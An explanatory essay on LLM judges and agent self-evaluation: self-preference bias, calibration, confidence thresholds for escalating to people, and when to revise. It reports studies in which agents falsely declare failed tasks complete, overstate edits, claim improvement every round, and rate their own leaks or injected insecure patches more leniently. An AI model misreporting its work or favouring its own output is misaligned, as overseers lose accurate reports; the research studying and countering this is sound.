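LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, a 23-point preference against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

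Models that judged well were often still biased for or against themselves. Of the thirteen that picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

The subtraction in step 4 doesn't cancel a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each outside pair is counted twice, once with each answer as the target, so the rate is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that favors long answers and one that penalizes them could have the same rate. Any preference LongCat has for its own writing style would therefore remain in its score.

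Newer models show a similar pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured themselves, even those whose answers generally ranked near the bottom. The gap was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

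Random ranking can't explain this result. If all eight judges ranked at random, each answer would average place 4.5 both from the model that wrote it and from the other judges, so the average gap would be zero. But the result could arise if the same preferences affect how a model writes and how it ranks. A model that favors detailed sourcing will probably write answers with detailed sourcing and rank them highly.

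These findings conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because the studies tested different kinds of answers. Roytburg and colleagues looked at answers that were plainly worse than the alternative, where most bad votes happen because the judge can't tell which answer is better. Yang and colleagues looked at answers of equal quality, where the judge's taste can affect the vote most. The effect sizes aren't comparable, but both studies found that some judges favour their own answers, that others are biased against them, and that more capable models can be biased too.

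They leave open whether the remaining effect comes from a model recognising its own work or from liking a style that it also writes in. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this by removing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections without knowing whose they were. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks; including them raises it to 0.18.

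This suggests that wording matters a good deal, at least for creative work. The distinction hardly affects a developer's decision when comparing agents, because an agent that shares a model with the judge may have an unfair advantage in either case.

### The same work, presented as the judge's own

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on tasks where a model acts and then rates its action. In one task, the model wrote a patch for a reported software bug and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's tests showed whether it was. The model gave its rating either in the same response as the patch, in its next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

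They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Unlike J, the AUROC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the pass mark.

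| Where the model rates its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Next turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same response | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones, which is why separation suffered. (The paper's text appears to attribute these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, while a caption says that GPT-5 rated its own code.)

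When Claude Opus 4 leaked a confidential document in a simulated office, it sometimes rated the leak 0 out of 10 for risk in the same conversation but 9 or 10 in a new one. The opposite reversal was five to ten times rarer. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one set-up, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

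A developer who tests self-review in the usual way will miss this effect. She would collect patches with known results, most of them written by people or other models, and ask the model to rate them. When Khullar and colleagues did this, the AUROC was 0.99, and it stayed there even when they inserted those patches into the conversation as if the model had written them. In the coding tasks, the full effect appeared only when the model had actually written the patch. The developer would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get about 0.9, and a pass mark based on the collected patches would let through more bad work than she planned.

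For a proper test, the developer has the agent do the tasks itself and rate each piece of work twice, first when it would in real use and then in a new conversation. The developer then compares both sets of ratings with the test results. The gap may well differ from the one in this study, which used short, single-action tasks. An AUROC of 0.99 is also remarkably high for a model that only reads a patch, since Luo and colleagues' agents missed many of their own errors even though they could run checks.

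Telling the judge who wrote the work has a smaller and less predictable effect. When Khullar and colleagues stated in a new conversation that the patch was the model's own, or another model's, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues found that labelling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points out of 7, whoever had made it, and all ten judges shifted in this direction. On research proposals, the same labels raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the score for feasibility. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in Khullar and colleagues' data, so the two results don't really conflict. In the medical study, revealing the actual model names instead reduced self-preference by about 0.09 places.

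It is better not to tell a judge who wrote the work. Saying that another model wrote it, to make the judge stricter, can lower the score of work that hasn't changed. Eight of Chae and colleagues' ten judges gave work with that label lower scores than the same work with no label.

### Agents that report their own progress

Most agents finish a task by reporting what they have done. These reports are much more accurate when the task has succeeded than when it has failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had three agents write code to control a robot and then state whether the task had succeeded. The agents correctly reported 88% to 98% of their successes but only 29% to 70% of their failures.

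Agents also misjudge their own work on computer tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of the altered runs. Between 54% and 85% of the runs that agents declared complete had failed. In one of these failed runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order.

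Coding agents' false claims often go just beyond what the agents have checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work achieved. One agent had to turn a text field into a drop-down list. It changed one form, saw the software build without errors and reported "All changes are in place", but two other controls on the page still used text fields.

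Agents that run everyday apps also make false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose databases record what an agent did. Agents that explicitly signal when they are done claimed success in 76% of their failures. Judges tended to believe a confident closing message.

A false report does more damage when an agent works in a loop, because the agent builds each change on the last one. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent edit a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator that the agent couldn't access calculated signups from features of the site, such as page size and the number of steps. In each round, the agent made a change, and an evaluator either kept it or restored the previous version. The researchers tested three evaluators, with three runs of six rounds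 for each. The site began with about 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Useless or harmful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | J | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 0 | 77 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 40% | 38% | 0.23 | 87 |
| The simulator's count | 0% | 0% | 1 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. Because it made the same claim every time, its reports could not be used to tell which changes had worked. In one run, it made three real improvements, which took signups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise and an extra form field, claimed an improvement each time, and brought signups down to 91.

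The stronger model did better, but 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. It had read every file and been warned in its instructions that decorative additions could reduce signups, but it still accepted a new header and a list of benefits that led to 23 fewer signups. It couldn't determine from the files how visitors would respond.

To check this explanation, Park and Choi gave the same evaluators a task with five requirements that anyone could verify by reading the site, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. On this task, the stronger model made no mistakes, but half of the changes accepted on the agent's own word were still useless.

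The simulator's perfect score in the table is guaranteed by design, because the simulator both made the decisions and measured the results. The researchers also chose how strongly each feature affected signups, so the 40% and 38% apply only to their simulated visitors. The contrast between the two tasks is more persuasive, although each was run only three times. In a further test, the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted a change, not the number of signups. The final average was 110 instead of 113, so most of the benefit seems to come from blocking bad changes rather than from the extra information.

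Park and Choi also describe a real web service that ran such a loop for about six weeks. The loop judged its own progress by whether it had produced a new analysis, and it accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated. Meanwhile, signups, payments and visits stayed at zero or flat. After the operators switched to an external check of real results, the agent began releasing changes instead of writing analyses. This is a single case with no comparison, but it shows that a loop can keep approving its own work for weeks while real results don't improve.

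### Remedies

Asking the judge to be fair does not seem to work. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about self-preference before it compared news summaries, and the warning corrected none of its biased votes. Altering the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of them, but also changed votes that had been right. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from asking for more reasoning, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

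Yang and colleagues had more success by making the judge choose between two answers on five separate criteria and taking the majority verdict. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's fell by 70%, so the other three must have averaged a reduction of less than 20%.

Changing the set-up is more promising, and the simplest change is to judge the work in a new conversation. In Khullar and colleagues' coding test, this alone raised the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.99. The judge should get the task, the finished work and any files it needs, but not the agent's account of how well it did. This takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, because the software can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. A new conversation doesn't remove self-preference, though, as the medical judges still favoured their own answers when they saw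 only unlabelled ones.

The next step is to use a judge from another model family, one with a different developer and lineage. A smaller or newer relative of the agent's model isn't neutral enough. *Who Judges Matters* compared judges from four families, none of which saw its own output. A candidate received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which is consistent with judges favouring a familiar style.

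Anyone who repeats this measurement should compare different judges' support for the same candidate. The more obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for others. That method made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. With the candidate fixed, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

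If a developer is comparing agents from two families, the judge should come from a third. The models in that study are old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A judge from a third family removes only the favouritism, because judges from different families can still share many of their mistakes, as those on Kohli's panel did.

Outside evidence takes the most work to set up, but it is the only one of these remedies that helps when the answer isn't in the text. The evaluator should look up the test results or the company's records itself, since the agent may have received a false confirmation. If the success of a task depends on such a record, a developer should start by giving the evaluator access to it, rather than spend money on an evaluator that reads transcripts better.

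The record must also measure what she wants. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent once removed the step in which users confirm their email address. Signups rose, which the simulator counted as an improvement, but the stronger model's feedback was that the change would only add unverified accounts. On a real service, that feedback would probably have been right, and the fix would be to count confirmed accounts instead.

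## Setting the confidence at which to act or ask a person

Some of a judge's verdicts are more reliable than others, and its overall error rates don't show which. Many judges can attach a confidence to each verdict. A developer can then accept the verdicts with high confidence and pass the rest to a stronger evaluator or a person, which is called escalation. This works only if the judge tends to be more confident when it is right, and the developer still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

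### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. To check this, a developer groups the judge's verdicts on a labelled set by confidence and counts the right ones in each group. Suppose the judge in the running example, which was right on 690 of 1,000 attempts, had stated these confidences:

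| Average stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The judge is overconfident in every group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of verdicts in each group:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.14.

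Small samples inflate the expected calibration error (ECE). With 100 labels spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated judge that is right about 80% of the time would still have an ECE of roughly 0.1, because ten verdicts are too few to measure a group's accuracy precisely.

Even when ECE is low, confidence can also be badly wrong for both acceptances and rejections. If every verdict from the judge had a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would be 0. But that confidence would be far too high for its acceptances, which are right 49% of the time, and far too low for its rejections, which are right 93% of the time. Checking calibration separately for acceptances and rejections is safer.

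### Calibration and ranking

Ranking verdicts by confidence is a separate ability. A judge does this well if its right verdicts usually have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The AUROC measures this too, here by comparing the confidence of right and wrong verdicts.

An evaluator's stated confidence can be about right on average and still be useless for finding its errors. In *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose the better of two answers correctly 87% of the time on the RewardBench dataset. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.059, but an AUROC of 0.485, which is no better than chance at separating correct choices from errors. The probabilities that the model assigned to its answers had a higher ECE, 0.092, but an AUROC of 0.752.

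A judge that ranks well but states inaccurate confidences is fairly easy to correct, because a labelled sample shows how often it is right at each level of confidence. However, the correction may not work on other tasks. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a judge's confidences more or less extreme by a common factor. One dataset needed more extreme confidences and two needed less extreme ones. On new items, the fitted corrections improved the probabilities for one dataset and made them worse for the other two.

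Poor ranking is harder to fix. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* that correcting the confidence scores can't change how many verdicts a developer can safely automate if the verdicts stay in the same order. To automate more, she needs a different judge or a different source of confidence.

### Where the confidence comes from

The confidence score that takes the least compute comes from token probabilities. If a model gives "success" a probability of 0.6 as its next word and "fail" 0.2, its confidence in success is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. If the provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, the developer can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or run it several times and measure how often the verdicts agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that a model can be well calibrated on one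 of these measures and badly on another, so published calibration figures need to be labeled with the measure used.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proposed another method, called simulated annotators. They showed the judge a few comparisons labelled by one person, asked for its verdict on a new case, repeated this with examples from four other people, and averaged the probabilities. Badshah and colleagues instead showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

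| Judge and dataset | Token probability | Stated | Simulated annotators | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MT-Bench | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RewardBench | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Simulated annotators did better than token probability in the first study, which supplied the top two rows, and worse in the second. The second study used a cruder version that counted the votes of five simulated people, so agreement could only be 3, 4 or 5 out of 5, and many cases were tied. Imitating particular people also probably doesn't matter much. When Jung and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo examples with random labels, the AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.71, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging.

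Stated confidence did worst in most of these tests, but those tests used old or small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Large reasoning models now do much better. In Li and colleagues' tests, the probabilities GPT-6 stated had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

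Agreement across repeated runs is weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it appears. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether agents had completed web tasks. A probability stated after step-by-step reasoning separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the share of votes across ten short answers. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company report, Dooskin (2026) used a panel of 16 votes to predict which of two web pages would win a real test with customers. The 16 votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The company could compare 31 unanimous predictions with an earlier run, and all 31 were the same. Yet the 33 unanimous predictions in the new test were right 76% of the time, while always choosing the newer design would have been right 94% of the time. That sample is too small to show that unanimity is worthless.

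Averaging over both orders is a sensible default for comparisons. It helps most with judges whose verdicts change with the order even when their confidence is high. In Li and colleagues' tests, it raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.82 to 0.91. It did not help JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and no text, because JEV's verdicts rarely changed with the order unless its confidence was already low.

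### The threshold that follows from the costs

Suppose that acting on a right verdict gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the verdict has a probability p of being right, acting gains on average

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

If a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for acting is 0.75. An acceptance from the judge in the running example has a 0.49 probability of being right, so it isn't enough to act on. If a second judge with the same error rates and independent errors also accepted, the probability would rise to 0.68, and a third such acceptance would raise it to 0.83. Real judges share many errors, so three acceptances would usually give a probability below 0.83.

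The p in this formula is the true probability that a verdict is right, not the judge's stated confidence. In the calibration table, a developer who acted on every verdict with a stated confidence above 0.75 would act on 535 right verdicts and 165 wrong ones, for a net gain of (535 − 3 × 165)G = 40G. If she used the measured accuracies instead, she would act only on the top group, for a net gain of (340 − 3 × 60)G = 160G.

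Asking a person adds a third option. Suppose a review costs C and always finds the truth. The developer then acts only when the verdict is right, so asking gains p × G − C on average. Acting without asking is better when the expected loss from errors, (1 − p) × L, is less than C, which means

p > 1 − C / L.

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above C / G. Suppose a good software patch is worth $10, a bad one costs $30 and a review costs $3. The developer should release a patch unread if its chance of being good is above 0.90, discard it unread if the chance is below 0.30, and have someone read it if the chance is in between. Releasing the patches accepted by the judge in the running example would lose about $10 per patch, while having someone read them first would gain about $1.90 per patch. The patches it rejects have only a 7% chance of being good, so the developer can discard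 them. At these values, a review that cost more than $7.50 would never be worthwhile.

### Selective judging

Developers often can't put a price on each error but can say what error rate they would tolerate. Selective judging starts from that limit:

1. Label a random sample of the cases the judge will face, and record its verdict and confidence on each.
2. Fix the highest tolerable error rate among the verdicts that will stand without review, such as 5%, and how sure to be of meeting it, such as 95%.
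3. List the confidence thresholds to try, from strict to loose, before looking at the errors.
4. At the first threshold, count the verdicts that reach it and the errors among them. Calculate an upper bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given those counts.
5. If the bound is within the limit, try the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
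6. In use, let the judge decide the cases that reach this threshold and escalate the rest.

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance that n independent verdicts would all be right would be 0.95 to the power n, which is 5.1% for 58 verdicts and 4.8% for 59. The developer therefore needs 59 verdicts with no errors to claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 5%. With one error the developer needs 93 verdicts, and with two, 124. Only verdicts that reach the confidence threshold count, so if half of them do, the developer needs about 118 labels to get 59 usable ones.

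The fixed order in step 3 matters because some threshold may look good by luck. A developer who tested 40 thresholds and kept the best-looking one would have to divide her allowed 5% risk of a false claim by 40, which would raise the number of error-free cases she needs from 59 to 131.

Jung and colleagues showed how much the upper bound matters. They wanted judges to agree with people on at least 90% of the summary comparisons the judges decided, and repeated the calibration 1,000 times with different samples. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in 42% of runs. Choosing the loosest threshold that gave under 10% errors in the sample met it in 47.5%. Their own method, which used the upper bound and several judges, met it in 90.8% of runs, as designed. It decided 56% of the comparisons, almost as many as the second method's 58%.

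*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge's agreement with people doesn't always rise with its confidence. That needn't invalidate a bound tested in a fixed order, but it can end the search for a threshold early and leave more cases for people. The paper trains a small network to produce confidence scores that rise more consistently with agreement.

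An error limit for the whole group can also hide bad decisions near the threshold. Suppose the judge decides 900 cases with 98% accuracy and another 100, just above the threshold, with 30% accuracy. The overall error rate is 8.8%, within a 10% limit, but acting on those 100 verdicts would lose money under the costs above. The developer should check the accuracy of the verdicts just above the threshold separately.

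### Comparing the guarantees

SCOPE uses a conformal method, whose guarantee depends on new cases being interchangeable with the labelled ones. At a 10% error limit, each correct verdict above the threshold adds 0.1 to a total and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the total at 1 or more. It therefore allows up to 9 errors in 100 automatic verdicts, while the 95% upper bound described above allows only 4.

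SCOPE's drawback is a weaker guarantee. It keeps the error rate within the limit on average over many possible calibration samples, but a developer normally calibrates once. Average error rates in the paper's tests were 9.7% to 9.9%, so close to the limit that many individual calibrations probably exceeded it.

A cascade tries a cheap judge first and sends the cases that judge is unsure about to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, moved on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, and left the remaining cases undecided. Li and colleagues used JEV first and GPT-6 for everything JEV was unsure about, so no case went to a person. Gan and colleagues set separate thresholds for rejecting an agent's attempt at a task and for releasing it as a success.

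| Method | Promise | Decided without a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | At most 10% errors, on average over calibrations | 25% to 98%, depending on judge and dataset | 9.7% to 9.9% errors |
| Jung and colleagues | At least 90% agreement with people, with 90% confidence | 56% | Kept in 91% of runs |
| Li and colleagues | At most 2 points less accurate than GPT-6, with 95% confidence | All; JEV decided 26% | 90.2% right, the same as GPT-6 |
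| Gan and colleagues | At most 10% errors among rejections, with 95% confidence | 30% of tool-use attempts, 59% of web attempts | 1.2% and 2.7% errors on new tasks |

These shares can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks and guarantees differ. SCOPE's advantage over simpler thresholds also comes partly from its confidence scores, which it averages over both orders of each pair. On MT-Bench, SCOPE let Qwen2.5 7B decide 25% of comparisons, while a threshold chosen from the raw error rate, without this averaging, let it decide 10%. SCOPE's safety margin can only make a threshold stricter, so the extra coverage must come from the better scores.

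Li and colleagues' promise is relative to GPT-6, so the cascade repeats any error that both judges make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 also misjudged 15 of the 75 cases that JEV got wrong. The cascade cost 27% of GPT-6's fee on easier comparisons, but 76% in the live test in the table, which used harder material. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades matched the best language-model judge on seven datasets at 6% to 47% of its cost.

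For agents, the most important result is that Gan and colleagues could certify only rejections. At a 10% error limit, they could not certify any judge to release even a small share of attempts as successes on any of their seven collections. The judge in the running example has the same imbalance. Its rejections are wrong 7% of the time, so all 450 could stand under a 10% limit, but its 550 acceptances would need review. This kind of automation saves people from reading failures, but someone still has to read the work before it is released.

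The certified shares also depend on sample size. On the smaller set of tasks that Gan and colleagues used for calibration, the method certified 15% of tool-use attempts and 54% of web attempts. A stronger model doesn't guarantee a larger share either. GPT-5.6 Sol could safely reject 70% of the web attempts but none of the tool-use attempts. On a large collection of code repairs, where hidden tests determined success and the transcript didn't show their results, the method certified nothing for any judge.

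An uncertain judge can search the web and try again before the case goes to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad tested this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026). On one dataset, with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of factual questions that Qwen3 8B could decide from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, it could decide almost none, with or without the search. Searching also made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so the second verdict needs its own threshold.

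The cases that reach a person are often ones people disagree on. Jung and colleagues found that, for chatbot answers, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the AI judges decided, compared with 82% on cases the judges left undecided. One reviewer's answer may therefore do little to settle an undecided case.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

All these guarantees depend on the labelled sample being representative of future cases, though some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met their target in more than 90% of runs. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, most of the pages had changed, but average error rates stayed within the limits.

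Reusing a threshold for a different kind of work is riskier. Li and colleagues could stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy on RewardBench using JEV alone, but on JudgeBench they needed a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 90% of pairs. In another test, they used 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, to choose a threshold of 0.7 for a cascade ending in GPT-5.6. That threshold worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. A developer whose agent does several kinds of work should set a separate threshold for each.

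An answer's style can also make a confidence threshold less reliable. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of pairs when the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. An agent that learns to write elaborately could therefore raise the error rate among verdicts accepted without human review, without lowering the judge's confidence. On long answers with no source to check them against, JEV's average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 54% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.50, so no threshold would have helped.

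Escalation can bias later checks. If people label only the cases that were difficult for the judge, those labels are little help in checking the verdicts accepted automatically. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from each human answer and reweights past answers to account for how it selected them. It needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the methods it was compared with, though it assumes that the human answers are correct. A simpler precaution is to also send a person a small random share of the automatic verdicts.

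### Repeated attempts at one task

The count of 59 assumes independent cases, but developers often run an agent many times on the same task. If a task is easy to misjudge, the judge may make the same mistake on every attempt. As with the effective votes of a panel, this correlation reduces what n attempts are worth. The number of independent cases is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same task. One of Gan and colleagues' collections had 512 attempts at 32 simple web tasks, or 16 per task, with a ρ of 0.80. Those attempts were worth 512 / 13, or about 39 independent cases.

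A certificate that ignored this allowed the judge to decide 98% of the attempts, with an error rate that was supposed to be at most 20%. The researchers repeatedly drew 32 tasks at random from the same collection, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rate. It exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws, when the certificate's limit was 5%. This happened on only one real collection, and the ordinary certificate held up in their simulations, so the risk seems greatest with few tasks and many similar attempts.

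An alternative, TaskBoot, chooses the threshold with the same kind of redrawing. It draws whole tasks, calculates the error rate among automatic verdicts in each draw, and accepts a threshold only if that rate is within the limit in nearly all the draws. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the error rate at the chosen threshold exceeded the limit at most 1% of the time. Methods with a strict mathematical guarantee could not certify a threshold on any of the real collections.

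However, TaskBoot can pass a threshold on very little evidence, because if the sample contains no errors, no draw will contain any either. On 21 attempts at seven tasks, it certified 62% of the attempts, a figure the researchers set aside. A developer using it should also apply the count of 59, or 29 for a 10% limit, and count tasks instead of attempts. With a ρ of 0.80, 60 labelled attempts count as only about five independent cases if they come from four tasks with 15 attempts each, but as 60 if each comes from a different task.

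## Deciding whether to accept a correction, revise again or stop

When an evaluator finds fault with an agent's work, the agent usually gets another try. The revision may fix the fault, leave it in place, or break something that worked. When the evaluator finds nothing wrong, the agent can stop, but the work may still be bad.

Luo and colleagues studied how well ten command-line agents manage this on their own. The agents were nearly always right when they reported an error, but they missed about four in ten wrong solutions, and only about half of the solutions they passed were correct. When they did find an error, they repaired it 49% of the time.

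To get these figures, the researchers had to replay each run up to the first complete solution rather than test only the finished work, which the agent may have changed a good deal since its first checks. To find that point, three language models read the log without seeing the official result and marked the command that completed the solution. They also recorded what the agent's first round of checks showed. A majority vote settled most disagreements among them.

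The replay worked in 98% of cases. The labelling was less reliable. On 20 logs that people had checked, the three models' labels were right only 77% to 87% of the time, so the study's percentages are approximate.

Finding errors and repairing them are different skills. Qwen3.5-9B was better than GPT-5.5 at catching its own errors, but it repaired only 24% of those it caught, while GPT-5.5 repaired 75%. On average, the share of correct solutions rose from 32% at the first complete attempt to 57% at the end. About 19 points of that 25-point gain came from errors that the first round of checks caught and the agent then repaired. The rest presumably came from later rounds.

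Training can improve both skills. Luo and colleagues let a small model write a solution, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the small model only on the checking and repair. Qwen3.5-27B's final success rate rose from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% after training on the stronger model's complete runs.

### When another revision is worth the risk

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a rule for deciding whether to revise again. It needs three probabilities:

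- α is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one.
- β is the chance that a revision turns a right answer into a wrong one.
- b is the belief in the current answer, meaning the probability that it is right given every verdict so far.

After one more revision, the answer is right if it was right and survived, or if it was wrong and the revision fixed it. The probability of this is

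b × (1 − β) + (1 − b) × α.

Subtracting b gives the expected change:

(1 − b) × α − b × β = α − b × (α + β).

This is positive only when

b < α / (α + β).

Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.8. In the running example, 30% of attempts are correct, an acceptance from the judge multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by 2.25, and a rejection divides them by six. If repeated verdicts are independent, the numbers are as follows.

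| Verdicts on the current answer | Belief | Chance of being right after one more revision |
|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| One acceptance | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Two acceptances | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Three acceptances | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The agent should keep revising until the judge has accepted the same answer three times. Many loops stop at the first acceptance, when the answer is as likely to be wrong as right and a revision would probably improve it.

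The threshold depends only on how good the agent is at revising, not on the judge's error rates. The judge matters because it determines the belief. Without a judge, an agent that revised every answer repeatedly would go from 30% correct to 55%, then 67.5%, and would level off at 80%, which is the threshold. To exceed 80%, the agent needs a judge that can identify which answers to leave alone.

The threshold should be lower when revisions use a lot of resources. If a revision must add at least 5 percentage points to be worthwhile, the threshold becomes (α − 0.05) / (α + β), or 0.7 here.

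An agent can also stop revising a patch without accepting it. At a belief of 0.83, another revision won't help, but in the earlier example with costs in dollars, a patch needed a probability of 0.90 to go out without a person reading it. The agent should therefore stop revising and pass the patch to a person.

To estimate α and β, a developer runs one round of revision on a set of labelled answers, some right and some wrong, with the same kind of feedback the agent will get in use. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a revision. With far fewer pairs, the threshold is very uncertain. If revisions break 3 of 30 right answers, β could be anywhere from 2% to 27%, and with α at 0.4 the threshold could be from 0.60 to 0.95.

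The two rates can also change during a run. In one of the paper's settings, revisions fixed about 42% of wrong answers in the first round but only 3% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors were fixed first. With β at about 2%, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.6. A developer who lets an agent revise five times should measure both rates separately for later rounds.

### Checks that repeat each other

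The belief of 0.83 assumes that the three acceptances are independent, but running the same judge three times rarely gives independent verdicts. Suppose the judge returns the same verdict on every run for half of all answers, while its runs are independent for the other half. In both halves, it still accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The probability that it accepts an answer three times in a row is then 0.81 if the answer is right and 0.23 if it is wrong. Three acceptances therefore multiply the odds that the answer is right by 3.5 instead of 11.4, and the belief rises only to 0.60.

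No number of acceptances from this judge could raise the belief that the answer is right above 0.61, so the agent could never reach the threshold by asking again. A developer who assumed the acceptances were independent would stop revising, although another revision would raise the chance of a right answer to 0.70.

The developer can avoid the assumption by running the judge three times on each labelled answer and finding what share of the answers it accepts all three times are right. She can then use that share as her estimate of the probability that a new answer accepted three times is right. If it is still below the threshold, she needs a different kind of check, such as a test that runs the code.

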